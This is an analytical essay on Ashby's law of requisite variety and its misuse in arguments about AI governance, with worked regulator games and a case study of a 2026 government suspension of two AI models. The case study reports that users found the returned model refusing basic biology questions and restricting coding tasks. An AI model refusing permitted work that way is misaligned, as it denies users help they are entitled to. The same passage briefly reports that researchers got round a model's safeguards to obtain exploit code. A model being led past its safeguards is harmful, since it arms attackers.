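# Appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety in AI ethics and governance

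## What Ashby's law says and how to test an appeal to it

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation. Disturbances push a system towards many different results, and a regulator responds to them to narrow that range. According to the law, the number of different responses the regulator can give limits how far it can narrow the range. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with little more than school algebra and summarised it as "variety can destroy variety".

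Writers on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) cite Ashby's law, or use its terms, to argue that AI is too complex to regulate, that rules for AI must be as complex as AI, that only AI can regulate AI, or that people cannot control a machine more capable than they are. The law supports a step in some of these arguments, but most also contain steps that it does not support. Telling them apart requires the law's exact statement, which is short, and its conditions, which people who quote it often leave out.

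### The game

Ashby sets regulation aside at first and describes a game in which two players, D and R, choose from a table of outcomes. D picks a row, then R sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby's first table has three rows and three columns, and the letters a, b and c each appear once in every row and column. R wants a and can always get it by answering row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1 and row 3 with column 3. R could also force b or c every time.

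In terms of regulation, D's moves are disturbances, the things that happen to a system and that the regulator must respond to. R is the regulator, meaning whatever chooses the response, which need not be a government agency. R's moves are the responses. The table represents the world as the regulator finds it, and each outcome results from a disturbance and a response together. For a living thing, the outcomes of interest are the values of its essential variables, quantities such as temperature or blood volume that have to stay within limits. The outcomes that count as success form the acceptable set. Ashby takes that set as given from outside ("the cat must keep itself dry, the fish must keep itself wet") and asks only how a regulator can keep outcomes within it.

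Variety is the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A string of twelve letters that uses only a, b and c has a variety of three. Ashby also uses the word to mean the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. Using the logarithm makes no difference except that division becomes subtraction.

A slightly larger game illustrates the law. D has six moves, 0 to 5, and R has three, 0 to 2. If D plays d and R plays r, the outcome is d − r, with 6 added if the result is negative, so 0 − 1 gives 5.

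| Disturbance | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If R always plays 0, all six outcomes occur. R can reduce these to two by answering disturbances 0, 1 and 2 with responses 0, 1 and 2, which always gives outcome 0, and disturbances 3, 4 and 5 with the same three responses, which always gives outcome 3. R cannot reduce this to one outcome, because each outcome appears once in each of the three columns, and so in only three of the six rows. The minimum is the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, 6/3 = 2, or in bits, 2.58 − 1.58 = 1.

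R cannot choose any two outcomes, though. Each outcome appears in three neighbouring rows, so a pair covers every row only if its members are three apart: 0 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 5. With {0, 3} as the acceptable set, R always succeeds. With {0, 1}, R fails whenever D plays 4 or 5, although the set is the same size and R has the same three responses.

### The bound, and what happens when outcomes repeat

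In the table above no column contains the same outcome twice. Ashby's familiar version of the law assumes this of every table. The general version does without the assumption and uses a repeat number, k: the largest number of disturbances that a single response turns into the same outcome. Write |D| for the number of disturbances, |R| for the number of responses and |O| for the number of outcomes that actually occur when R follows some fixed strategy and D tries every move. Then, whatever the strategy,

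|O| ≥ |D| / (k × |R|).

To prove the bound, we label each disturbance with the one response a strategy gives it and the outcome that results. There are at most |R| × |O| different labels, and by the definition of k, at most k disturbances can share a label. So |D| is at most k × |R| × |O|, and dividing by k × |R| gives the bound. Taking logarithms gives V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log k. Ashby's familiar form is the case k = 1, where log k is zero.

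Ashby at first excluded tables in which an outcome repeats within a column, because they make R's game too easy to be interesting. A few pages later he allowed repeats, and subtracted log k from the bound for the case where each outcome occurs k times in its column. (The web edition mistakenly prints "log V_R" in this formula, although V_R is already a logarithm.) So the general form is Ashby's own, and citing him for the narrow form alone leaves out part of his treatment.

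Ashby gave an example of how much difference repeats make. His second table has five disturbances (1 to 5) and four responses (α to δ), but only three different outcomes, so every column has repeats. If R wants outcome a, response γ produces it against disturbances 1 to 4 and β produces it against 5, so two responses are enough to hold the outcome at a against all five disturbances. In one exercise, Ashby asks how R could simplify its play if D never chose 5. R could then get a every time by always playing γ. For the full table, k is 4 and the bound is 5/16, so the law rules out nothing.

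Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to meet each thrust with its own parry. He was interested in the fencer, which is probably why the k = 1 form became the famous one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for the shell by subtracting from the bound a further term K for buffering, which corresponds to log k.

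Recent writing on AI tends to omit this term. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a cybernetics of AI agents, restates the law as the claim that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. Ashby's second table is a counterexample to the claim as stated. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, write the bound as an equality: the least possible variety of outcomes is the variety of the disturbances minus that of the regulator, or zero if that difference is negative. They infer that a regulator can determine the outcome only if it has at least as much variety as what it regulates.

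The table Ashby used for his proof refutes the equality, though he too invites it by calling V(D) − V(R) the "minimum". The table has nine disturbances, three responses and no repeats within a column, so the bound is three outcomes. Row 1 contains only f and k, row 4 only b, row 5 only c and q, row 7 only d and j, and row 9 only h, l and n. No two of these rows share an outcome, so R cannot get below five outcomes, which the best strategy achieves. The law gives a lower bound, and the minimum achievable in a particular world may be well above it.

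*From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) is more careful, noting that the proof assumes a different system state for each state of the environment. A macroscopic controller does not need a different state for each microscopic difference in the environment. A room heater, for example, need not respond to the position of each air molecule. The same passage adds that the environment may exert a force too large for any change of state in the system to counter, however many states the system has.

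### Information, and the regulator that acts at random

Counting responses can overstate what the regulator R can do, because it includes every response R has and assumes that R sees the disturbance and picks well. A version of the law in terms of probability drops this assumption.

Let D now choose its moves with fixed probabilities. The entropy H(D) measures the uncertainty about the disturbance in bits, and for six equally likely disturbances it is 2.58. The mutual information I(D;R) measures how far knowledge of the response would reduce that uncertainty. It is zero when the response has nothing to do with the disturbance. For k = 1,

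H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The proof takes two lines:

1. For any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes (that is what k = 1 means), so the uncertainty left once R is known is the same for both: H(O|R) = H(D|R).
2. Knowing R cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(O) ≥ H(O|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

With repeats, the floor drops by at most a further log k. Ashby's own formula has H(R) minus the uncertainty in R once D is known, where the version above has the mutual information I(D;R). *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) notes that the two are equal.

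In the six-disturbance game, R's response under the best strategy carries 1.58 bits of information about the disturbance, and the outcomes 0 and 3 occur equally often, giving an entropy of 1 bit. If R instead chooses among the same three responses by rolling a die, its variety is unchanged, but I(D;R) is zero. All six outcomes then occur equally often, and the entropy stays at 2.58 bits, so R removes no uncertainty. Random responses can even add uncertainty. If D always plays 0, there is no uncertainty for R to remove, and rolling the die creates 1.58 bits of it.

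Now suppose R has only partial information and can tell just whether the disturbance is odd or even. The best it can do is answer even disturbances with 0 and odd ones with 1, which leaves the outcomes 0, 2 and 4. R got one bit of information about the disturbance and removed exactly one bit of outcome variety. Its third response is of no use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given what it senses and how it maps that to actions. The paper holds that the law concerns effective variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks intrinsic variety, but even a powerful heater lacks effective variety if its thermometer takes readings too rarely.

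*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proves a related result for a chain of causes. A challenge with two equally likely values affects a sensor, the sensor affects an action, and the action affects an external response, which succeeds if it matches the challenge. If the response is wrong with probability ε, below one half, then each link in the chain must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A regulator that is right nine times in ten needs at least 0.53 bits at every link, so a better sensor cannot make up for a weak link between action and response. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no other path runs from challenge to response and that no fixed response succeeds more than half the time. The second assumption has much the same role as k = 1 in Ashby's law. The information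 is averaged over background conditions, so the result guarantees nothing about any particular one.

Ashby saw that his law was close to the tenth theorem of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which concerns a noisy message and a separate channel that carries corrections to the receiver. As worded in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, the correction channel can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity equals the information the noise has destroyed, but not if its capacity is smaller. Replacing noise with disturbance and the correction channel with a regulator gives Ashby's law. Ashby drew this parallel in the book and returned to it in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991), the reprint of a 1958 paper.

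An exercise in the book illustrates this with a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' combined variety is ten million. Even with perfect intelligence he could not regulate completely, because he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. The calculation depends on how much information he can receive and send, not on how many soldiers he has.

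### What the law leaves out

The law states only a necessary condition. The regulator in the nine-row table meets it but still cannot do what the arithmetic seems to permit. Regulators can fail in several other ways, such as by holding the outcome constant at the wrong value. A thermostat stuck at 90°C produces outcomes with almost no variety, but the bath is far too hot. As Girolami and colleagues put it, a regulator must be able to reach the desirable states, and counting the states it can reach doesn't show whether those are among them.

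Timing also matters. In the game, R sees D's move and responds before the outcome arrives, but many real regulators cannot do this. A thermostat cannot detect a cold flask about to be placed in the water and reacts only once the temperature drops. Ashby showed that a regulator that receives information about the disturbance only through the error it is supposed to prevent can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it receives. He added that partial success is often enough, because small errors can give warning of large ones.

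A regulator's response also has to affect the system. Ashby's examples of restricted regulators include a driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder is stuck. The driver lacks information. The ship's helmsman may have full information and many wheel positions to choose from, but he lacks influence, which is the degree to which a chosen action takes effect.

A set's variety depends on which of its elements an observer can distinguish. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. Close up, an observer can distinguish 64 signals. From a distance the arms look alike, so the observer cannot tell "left up, right down" from its mirror image and can distinguish only 36. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, makes the wider point that systems thinking brings its own simplifying assumptions and modelling choices, and how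 one counts disturbances is such a choice.

Disturbances can be counted finely or coarsely, as long as k is based on the same count. In the six-disturbance game, suppose the only thing that matters is whether the outcome is odd or even. If we count six disturbances, each response turns three of them into the same outcome, so k = 3 and two responses give a floor of 6/(3 × 2) = 1. If we count only two disturbances, odd and even, then k = 1 and the floor is 2/2 = 1. Two responses suffice either way. Combining six disturbances with k = 1 would give a floor of 6/2 = 3 outcomes, which could lead an author to conclude wrongly that the task is impossible.

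The same mistake is easy to make when disturbances repeat over time. Ashby imagines a water bath that meets one of three disturbances each minute. Over 400 disturbances there are 3 to the power 400 possible histories, too many for any regulator to list. But the regulator also acts 400 times, so a table of three entries is enough to handle any of these histories. Variety also shrinks when the parts of a disturbance depend on one another. Three traffic lamps could show eight combinations, but the British sequence uses only four. Ashby calls such a dependence a constraint, and thought that when a regulator's capacity is fixed and its task looks impossible, the only hope is to find one.

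Last, the law does not cover intelligence, complexity or what the regulator is made of, and the last omission is deliberate. The theorem concerns arrangements in a rectangular table, so no new device can overthrow it and no experiment supports it. Girolami and colleagues describe it as essentially a form of the second law of thermodynamics, which may be a fruitful way to connect it with physics, but the proof above uses no physics. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept a "limited tautology", contradicted by a wide class of phenomena if taken as an empirical truth. This seems half right. No phenomenon can contradict the general bound, which is arithmetic, but phenomena can contradict the k = 1 form when someone applies it to a world full of repeats. Dewhurst also has a good practical worry that a designer who believes the slogan may miss an effective controller,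 most likely a simple one that handles many cases in the same way.

Ashby cautioned that a system is hard to regulate because of the variety in its disturbances, not its size, though the two tend to go together. Variety is only one of several rival measures of complexity, though *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) reports a generalised "law of requisite complexity" in which the two words are synonyms. At the end of the book, Ashby speculated that intellectual power may amount to a power of appropriate selection. The word "appropriate" matters here, because a beginner at chess who overlooks a mate in one may play any of thirty moves, while a master will play the one that wins.

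### Five questions and three verdicts

The conditions of the theorem translate into five questions for anyone who appeals to it.

1. What is the disturbance? "AI" is not an answer, since the law needs a set of distinct events that threaten some outcome. Much of what a complicated system does threatens nothing that the regulator cares about, and those doings do not belong in the count.

2. Who or what regulates? The answer can change the arithmetic completely. Ashby himself claimed that Hitler's control over Germany came, by the law, to "1 man-power". The figure holds only if the regulator is one man's nervous system. Include the party, the police and the civil service in R and it is far larger. (Ashby did say that the future would have to test the claim.) It is also worth asking what this regulator can sense and whether its actions have any influence.

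3. Which outcomes are acceptable? Every outcome that occurs has to lie in the acceptable set, so if that set has |A| members, the regulator needs at least |D| / (k × |A|) responses. Say there are 1,200 disturbances, four acceptable outcomes, and a k of 50. The floor is then six responses, where the slogan would suggest 1,200. Six may still not be enough, because the table may be an awkward one. Ashby mentions, without enthusiasm, that a regulator can also succeed by lowering its standards.

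4. Does one response cover many disturbances? If so, k is greater than 1 and the familiar form of the law does not apply. In AI governance the obvious candidate is the off switch. Someone who claims that k = 1 owes a reason why each disturbance in the set needs an answer of its own.

5. How did the author count variety? Disturbances and responses need the same fineness of description and the same stretch of time, and the count should allow for constraints. Quite often there is no count, only an impression that one side has more of something.

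After answering these questions, a reader can give each step of an argument one of three verdicts. The step follows from the law if the author has identified the sets and the step stays within the bound, with the right k. It rests on analogy if it applies the theorem's language to a case where nobody has identified the sets or checked the conditions. Such a step can be sensible, but its support has to come from evidence about the case, not from the proof. The third verdict is that the step confuses variety with capability, which is how well a system achieves goals across tasks. A random number generator has enormous variety but almost no capability, and a thermostat with two settings does its job with one bit of variety.

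A single argument can contain all three kinds, as in this invented example: "A regulator with three responses that faces six disturbances, each needing its own answer, must leave at least two outcomes. A safety agency confronted with the uses of a new AI system is in that position. The system is more intelligent than the agency's staff, so it has more variety than they do, and the agency will fail." The first sentence follows from the law. The second is an analogy, which could be a good one if somebody listed the uses and found that no rule covers several of them at once. The third infers variety from intelligence, which the theorem does not justify. The agency may still fail, but the reasons would have to come from something other than Ashby's law.

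## The claim that AI is too complex to regulate

People who argue that AI is too complex to regulate seldom mention Ashby, though some use his vocabulary. A clear example is *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets. AEI argues that risk management suits older AI, which it calls "Good Old-Fashioned AI" and equates with big data tools. Generative models such as ChatGPT, it says, bring "near-infinite variety", and even the developers of applications built on them cannot explain how they arrive at their results. AEI concludes that policymakers should resist the rush to regulate and learn from experience with the new systems. It uses Ashby's term "variety" to discuss regulation, which was also his subject, but cites neither him nor his law, so readers have to work out what support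 the law gives its argument.

The contrast between the two kinds of AI has some merit. A predictive system, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes it, has an intended task that its makers can express in specific training data. One example is a model that scores loan applications. The same chatbot, however, may draft a poem, a contract and a computer virus, and nobody can list in advance what people will ask it to do. In a longer AEI report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) infers that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen.

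Howell's reasons mostly concern knowledge. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. The EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times by Howell's count, and mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense. Regulators know less than the companies they oversee, and the companies are still finding out what their own systems can do. In *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, Howell (2024) adds that models, firms and users form a system whose behaviour nobody can predict from its parts, while existing rules cover only dangers already identified. A regulator in this position lacks information, which is a separate matter from whether it lacks responses.

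Weissinger (2021), in *AI, Complexity, and Regulation*, argues more generally that regulation works less well the more complicated an area is and the harder its objectives are to measure. Weissinger calls the relationship "inversely proportional", but there is no unit of complexity that would allow such a calculation. Aircraft are complex too, but their regulators have clear, measurable objectives and uniform subsystems to work with. In Ashby's terms, uniformity lets one inspection procedure cover thousands of parts, and a clear objective amounts to an acceptable set that someone has already fixed. An objective such as fairness changes its meaning from case to case, and Ashby's theorem does not help define it, because the theorem takes the acceptable set as given. Weissinger thinks that enough investment can overcome the complexity, and that the bigger obstacle is political, because those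 who use AI have far more power than those they use it on.

Heidelberg (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim in *Nobody's Decision*, an October essay subtitled "Why No One Can Regulate the Rogue AI". Heidelberg argues that early thinkers such as Herbert Simon, who worked on both computing and organisation theory, looked to AI because modern society required more order than human minds could supply. On this view, AI is already one of society's means of control, so any attempt to regulate it will need more AI. Heidelberg calls the problem "iatrogenic", the medical word for an illness caused by treatment.

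This argument is about dependence, not variety, and it falls short of the subtitle's claim. Police forces are also instruments of control, and courts restrain them, if unevenly. Even if regulators will need AI to regulate AI, that doesn't show that regulation is impossible. Heidelberg's stronger point is that societies rely so heavily on digital systems that a threat to them could paralyse trade, electricity and finance. The more societies come to rely on AI in the same way, the more disruptive it will be to switch off.

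### The missing premise

None of these writers sets out a full argument from Ashby's law. The best one available to them would go like this:

1. A generative model can behave in a vast number of ways.
2. Regulators have only a few responses.
3. A few responses cannot reduce a vast number of behaviours to a few acceptable outcomes.
4. So regulation fails.

The first two steps are plausible, although much of the variety in the first is harmless and does not count as disturbance. Even if there are very many real disturbances, the third step follows from the law only with the further premise that different behaviours lead to different outcomes under any given response (k = 1). Without that premise, the lower bound on the number of outcomes is |D| / (k × |R|), and a large enough k offsets any |D|. Anyone who takes the third step without showing that k is small is relying on analogy.

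The premise is easy to leave out when summarizing the law. Strix's *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on Ashby's chapter, includes it halfway through the proof but omits it from the conclusion. Principia Cybernetica Web similarly describes a controller's variety as an upper bound on the variety it can control. Someone who learned the law from either summary would probably find the third step obvious.

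The premise is close to true for some tasks. If a regulator had to replace every wrong answer from a chatbot with the right one, it would need one correction for a mistaken drug dose and another for a misquoted statute, and the number of corrections would grow roughly with the number of mistakes. An agency with only a handful of responses would fail at this job for the reason Ashby gave. But agencies rarely take on such jobs. They license, ban, fine and recall, and each of these responses covers many behaviours at once.

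Howell's remedy is of this type. Since nobody can foresee the harms, Howell recommends redress after the fact and suggests insurance. Compensation succeeds if the victim gets paid, even though it does not prevent the injury. A single rule on who pays can therefore cover any number of kinds of harm, including ones nobody had thought of. Howell also prefers rules for particular uses to generic ones, and use-specific rules would increase the number of available responses. However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are retreating from AI and that insurance has become an "accidental brake" on American adoption of the technology.

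### The off switch

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 possible behaviours and its regulator has two responses, allow and stop. If k were 1, the regulator could not get below 500,000 different outcomes, and the task would look hopeless. But "stop" turns every behaviour into the same outcome, "halted", so k is 1,000,000 and the floor is

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 × 2) = 1/2.

A lower bound of one half on the number of outcomes rules nothing out, because at least one outcome always occurs. A regulator that always chooses "stop" holds the outcome at "halted", even if the system has a trillion possible behaviours.

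People build AI systems to do something, so the example should also require that useful work continue. In this version, 990,000 of the behaviours are useful and 10,000 are harmful.

| Behaviour | Allow | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Useful (990,000) | Work done | Work lost |
| Harmful (10,000) | Harm done | Harm prevented |

The acceptable outcomes are "work done" and "harm prevented". The regulator now needs both responses, since always allowing lets the harm through and always stopping loses the work. The two are enough, because the regulator can allow the useful behaviours and stop the harmful ones. The demand for useful work has raised the number of responses needed from one to two, and the regulator already had both.

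The difficulty is in telling which behaviours are harmful, even though the regulator needs very little information, measured in bits. If all the behaviours are equally likely, identifying one of them takes 19.9 bits, while knowing whether it is harmful takes only 0.08 bits on average, because nearly all of them are harmless. The probability version of the law requires the regulator's response to carry that information, but it does not measure how hard the information is to get. An expert might need a week to reach a yes-or-no answer about whether a program is an attack or a security test, and might never reach one without knowing who asked for the program.

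Even small error rates can lead a regulator to stop more useful behaviours than harmful ones. Suppose the regulator recognises 99% of harmful behaviours and mistakes 2% of useful ones for harmful. If each of the million behaviours occurs once, the regulator stops 9,900 harmful behaviours and lets 100 through, but it also stops 19,800 useful ones, so two-thirds of its interventions are mistakes. Adding a third response, milder than stopping, could make each mistake less damaging, but reducing the number of mistakes would require better recognition.

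### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used something close to an off switch on two AI models. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing the models to any foreign national (Kahn, 2026).

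The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused general access to a model to be suspended.

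The order distinguished between two groups of users by nationality, but Anthropic could not tell them apart, so a measure against one group cut off both. A wider choice of orders would not have helped much, because any order that depended on nationality would have had the same problem.

The government controlled whether people could use these two models at all. The letter that ended the controls also dealt with availability. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". An off switch is enough to control availability. One order stopped all general access, and the Commerce Department did not need a list of the things Fable might do.

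The order did not control how Fable behaves in use, such as how it responds when asked to look for flaws in a program. It also did not stop people from getting similar help elsewhere. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit.

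Fable's behaviour changed when Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. Some false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it had already made that margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. Blocked requests go to an older model. This part of the system therefore has roughly two responses, answer or hand over, and how well it works depends on how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests. Anthropic treats biology the same way. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes better classifiers as one way to widen access, but Anthropic still hands over requests in fields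 such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

The stop did affect behaviour indirectly, since Anthropic developed the classifier in close cooperation with the government while its models were unavailable. An agency with one blunt response can sometimes get a company to use its own more precise responses. The stop also depended on Anthropic's control over access to the models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. "Stop" would then no longer halt every copy, and the regulator's problem would be a lack of influence.

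Commerce's intervention seems to have outlasted the controls. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, Conner (2026) notes that the administration has not published its framework for such releases, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. In a longer analysis for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner objects that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. This is a serious complaint about too much control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is too complex for governments to control.

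### What blunt responses cost

A defender of AEI could accept all this and reply that the dispute is over how much a government destroys by switching things off, since nobody doubted its ability to do so. AEI's main historical example of such harm is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle and so kept the vehicle to walking pace. AEI finds three faults with the rule. It denied travellers the benefit of speed. It reflected lawmakers' worry about runaways, which were more likely with horses than with engines. It also kept the public from learning to watch for fast vehicles, so many more people were hurt after Parliament repealed the rule in 1896. AEI expects rules modelled on older AI to fail in the same three ways. Howell had used the same example a year earlier, in *Can AI Regulation Really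 Make Us Safe(r)?*, and wrote of a false sense of security.

Some of the history is doubtful. In the passage AEI quotes, the person with the flag has to warn riders and help horses past, which suggests that lawmakers feared the engine would frighten horses, a danger the new machine did create. AEI gives no figures for injuries after the repeal. Its American example is a Vermont law of 1894 that it says lasted two years. That law can hardly have slowed anyone down, since the first car seems to have reached Vermont in 1898. But the flag rule was written for heavy steam engines and still governed light motor cars thirty years later, so it is a fair example of a burdensome rule.

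The locomotive is a poor example of a technology too complex to regulate. The flag controlled the speed of every locomotive with a single response, whatever the design and whoever was driving. By AEI's own account, the problem was that the flag succeeded in controlling speed.

The June withdrawal also caused problems. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and criticised the government for acting after release, when customers already depended on the model. After the models came back, users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

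AEI's *AI Regulation Increases Certainty but for Whom* argues that a complex and uncertain world needs a diversity of applications, and that regulating this diversity too soon closes off options people may need later. This is closer to Ashby than AEI's talk of near-infinite variety, because it treats variety as a resource for those who have to respond. If society is the regulator, each application that a rule prevents might have been a useful response to some future disturbance. The analogy is reasonable, but it remains only an analogy until somebody shows which disturbances are coming and that the lost applications would have met them. A rule can also keep options open by preventing irreversible damage.

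The case for waiting to regulate AI does not depend on Ashby's law. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that when regulators know little about a technology's risks and benefits, prescriptive rules often do more harm than good, and waiting has an option value because a later decision can use better information. In the simplest case, let p be the probability that stopping a system would prevent a harm of size h, and let c be the loss from stopping it, including lost use and lost learning. Stopping is worthwhile if p × h is greater than c. This comparison does not include the number of possible behaviours or responses, so regulators should leave alone even a system that can do only three things if c is the larger, and should stop even one with close to infinite variety if h is large enough.

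AI's complexity doesn't settle when to regulate it either. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) starts from much the same premise as AEI, that AI is a complex system and governing it involves deep uncertainty. Drawing on public health and climate change, it recommends early intervention that regulators can scale up, institutions that adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a timely response. AEI's advice to learn from experience is good if early failures are small, visible and reversible, as near misses with slow cars usually are, but bad if people cannot recover from the first clear failure.

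## The claim that regulation must be as complex as the AI it governs

Some people who think AI is too complex for existing rules conclude that regulation must become equally complex, not that governments should hold back. Ashby's law is explicit in this argument, as one of the foundations of "cybernetic governance", an approach that applies the theory of control to the study of government.

Advocates of the approach argue that as technologies combine, governance has to become more complex and better integrated to keep up. A soldier might, for example, have a powered exoskeleton, a brain implant and AI software that connects the two. Humanitarian law governs what the soldier may do in war, data protection law governs the data, medical ethics governs the experiments behind the implant, and AI rules may govern the software. These rules developed separately, so they overlap in some places, conflict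 in others and leave gaps.

This argument appeals to two versions of Ashby's law. The first requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. The second requires at least as much variety as the whole system it regulates, which is much more. An exoskeleton, for example, can take a vast number of positions, but only the few that injure someone or break a law are disturbances. Both versions also assume k = 1, meaning that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

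Advocates of this claim derive three options from Ashby's law. Governments can increase the variety of regulation, restrict the complexity of the technology, or rely on general principles that cover many technologies. One example of such a principle is the Martens Clause in the Hague Convention of 1899, which protects people in war where no specific rule applies.

Increasing the regulator's responses and reducing the disturbances both lower Ashby's bound, so his law supports both options. But it cannot be used to choose between them without a count of disturbances and responses, which the argument lacks. The third option, general principles, works for a different reason. One principle handles many cases, so k is large, and regulation can be much simpler than the technology it governs. This undermines the claim that regulation must match the technology's complexity. The claim's advocates partly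 accept this, granting that more regulation is not always better and that piling up legal frameworks brings conflict, expense and uncertainty about which rule applies. These points are sensible, but they come from experience with law, not from Ashby's theorem.

### From variety to complexity

Ashby's theorem is about variety, so a conclusion about complexity needs a further step. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson credits Bar-Yam's *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004) with noticing that variety can be a synonym for complexity. Gershenson then generalises Ashby's law to a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls.

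Gershenson asserts the new law without proving it. The only support for generalising Ashby's law is the use of "complexity" as a synonym for "variety". Other writers also adopt this usage. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies these ideas to the military, stipulates that the two words are interchangeable. If complexity just means variety, the new law is Ashby's law under another name and holds under the same conditions. But Gershenson then defines complexity differently, using a measure from *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013).

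The measure starts with I, the entropy of a system scaled to run from 0, when its next state is certain, to 1, when all its states are equally likely. Complexity is then

C = 4 × I × (1 − I).

The complexity measure C is highest halfway between order and randomness, and zero at both extremes. A system with a million equally likely states therefore has high variety but a C of zero.

With this measure, the law of requisite complexity is false. Suppose a disturbance has four possible values, of which only two ever occur, equally often. Its entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 2, so I = 0.5 and C = 1, the maximum. A regulator with two responses uses one to cancel each disturbance. It uses them equally often, so I = 1 and C = 0. The regulator has no complexity, and yet it perfectly controls a disturbance of maximum complexity. (It may seem like cheating to include values that never occur, but Fernández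 and colleagues do this in a worked example of their own, a string in base 4 that never contains the digit 2.)

Gershenson has some evidence from traffic lights that adjust to the traffic. The lights perform close to the theoretical optimum, and at almost all traffic densities they are more complex than the traffic they control. They fall furthest short of the optimum at the densities where they are less complex than the traffic. This is a good reason to study the measure of complexity further, but a correlation in one application cannot establish a law for all controllers.

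A simple gate on a lake also provides a counterexample, without any formula. Fernández and colleagues tested their measures on a simulated Arctic lake with 20 physical and chemical variables, such as temperature, light and acidity, and sorted each variable's values into ten classes, which allows up to 10²⁰ combinations. A gate at the lake's outlet with only two positions could keep the water level between two marks, using a float that opens it when the water is high and closes it when the water is low. This works as long as the gate can release water faster than it flows in, and the inflow makes up for evaporation. The gate needs no information about light, acidity or most of the other variables.

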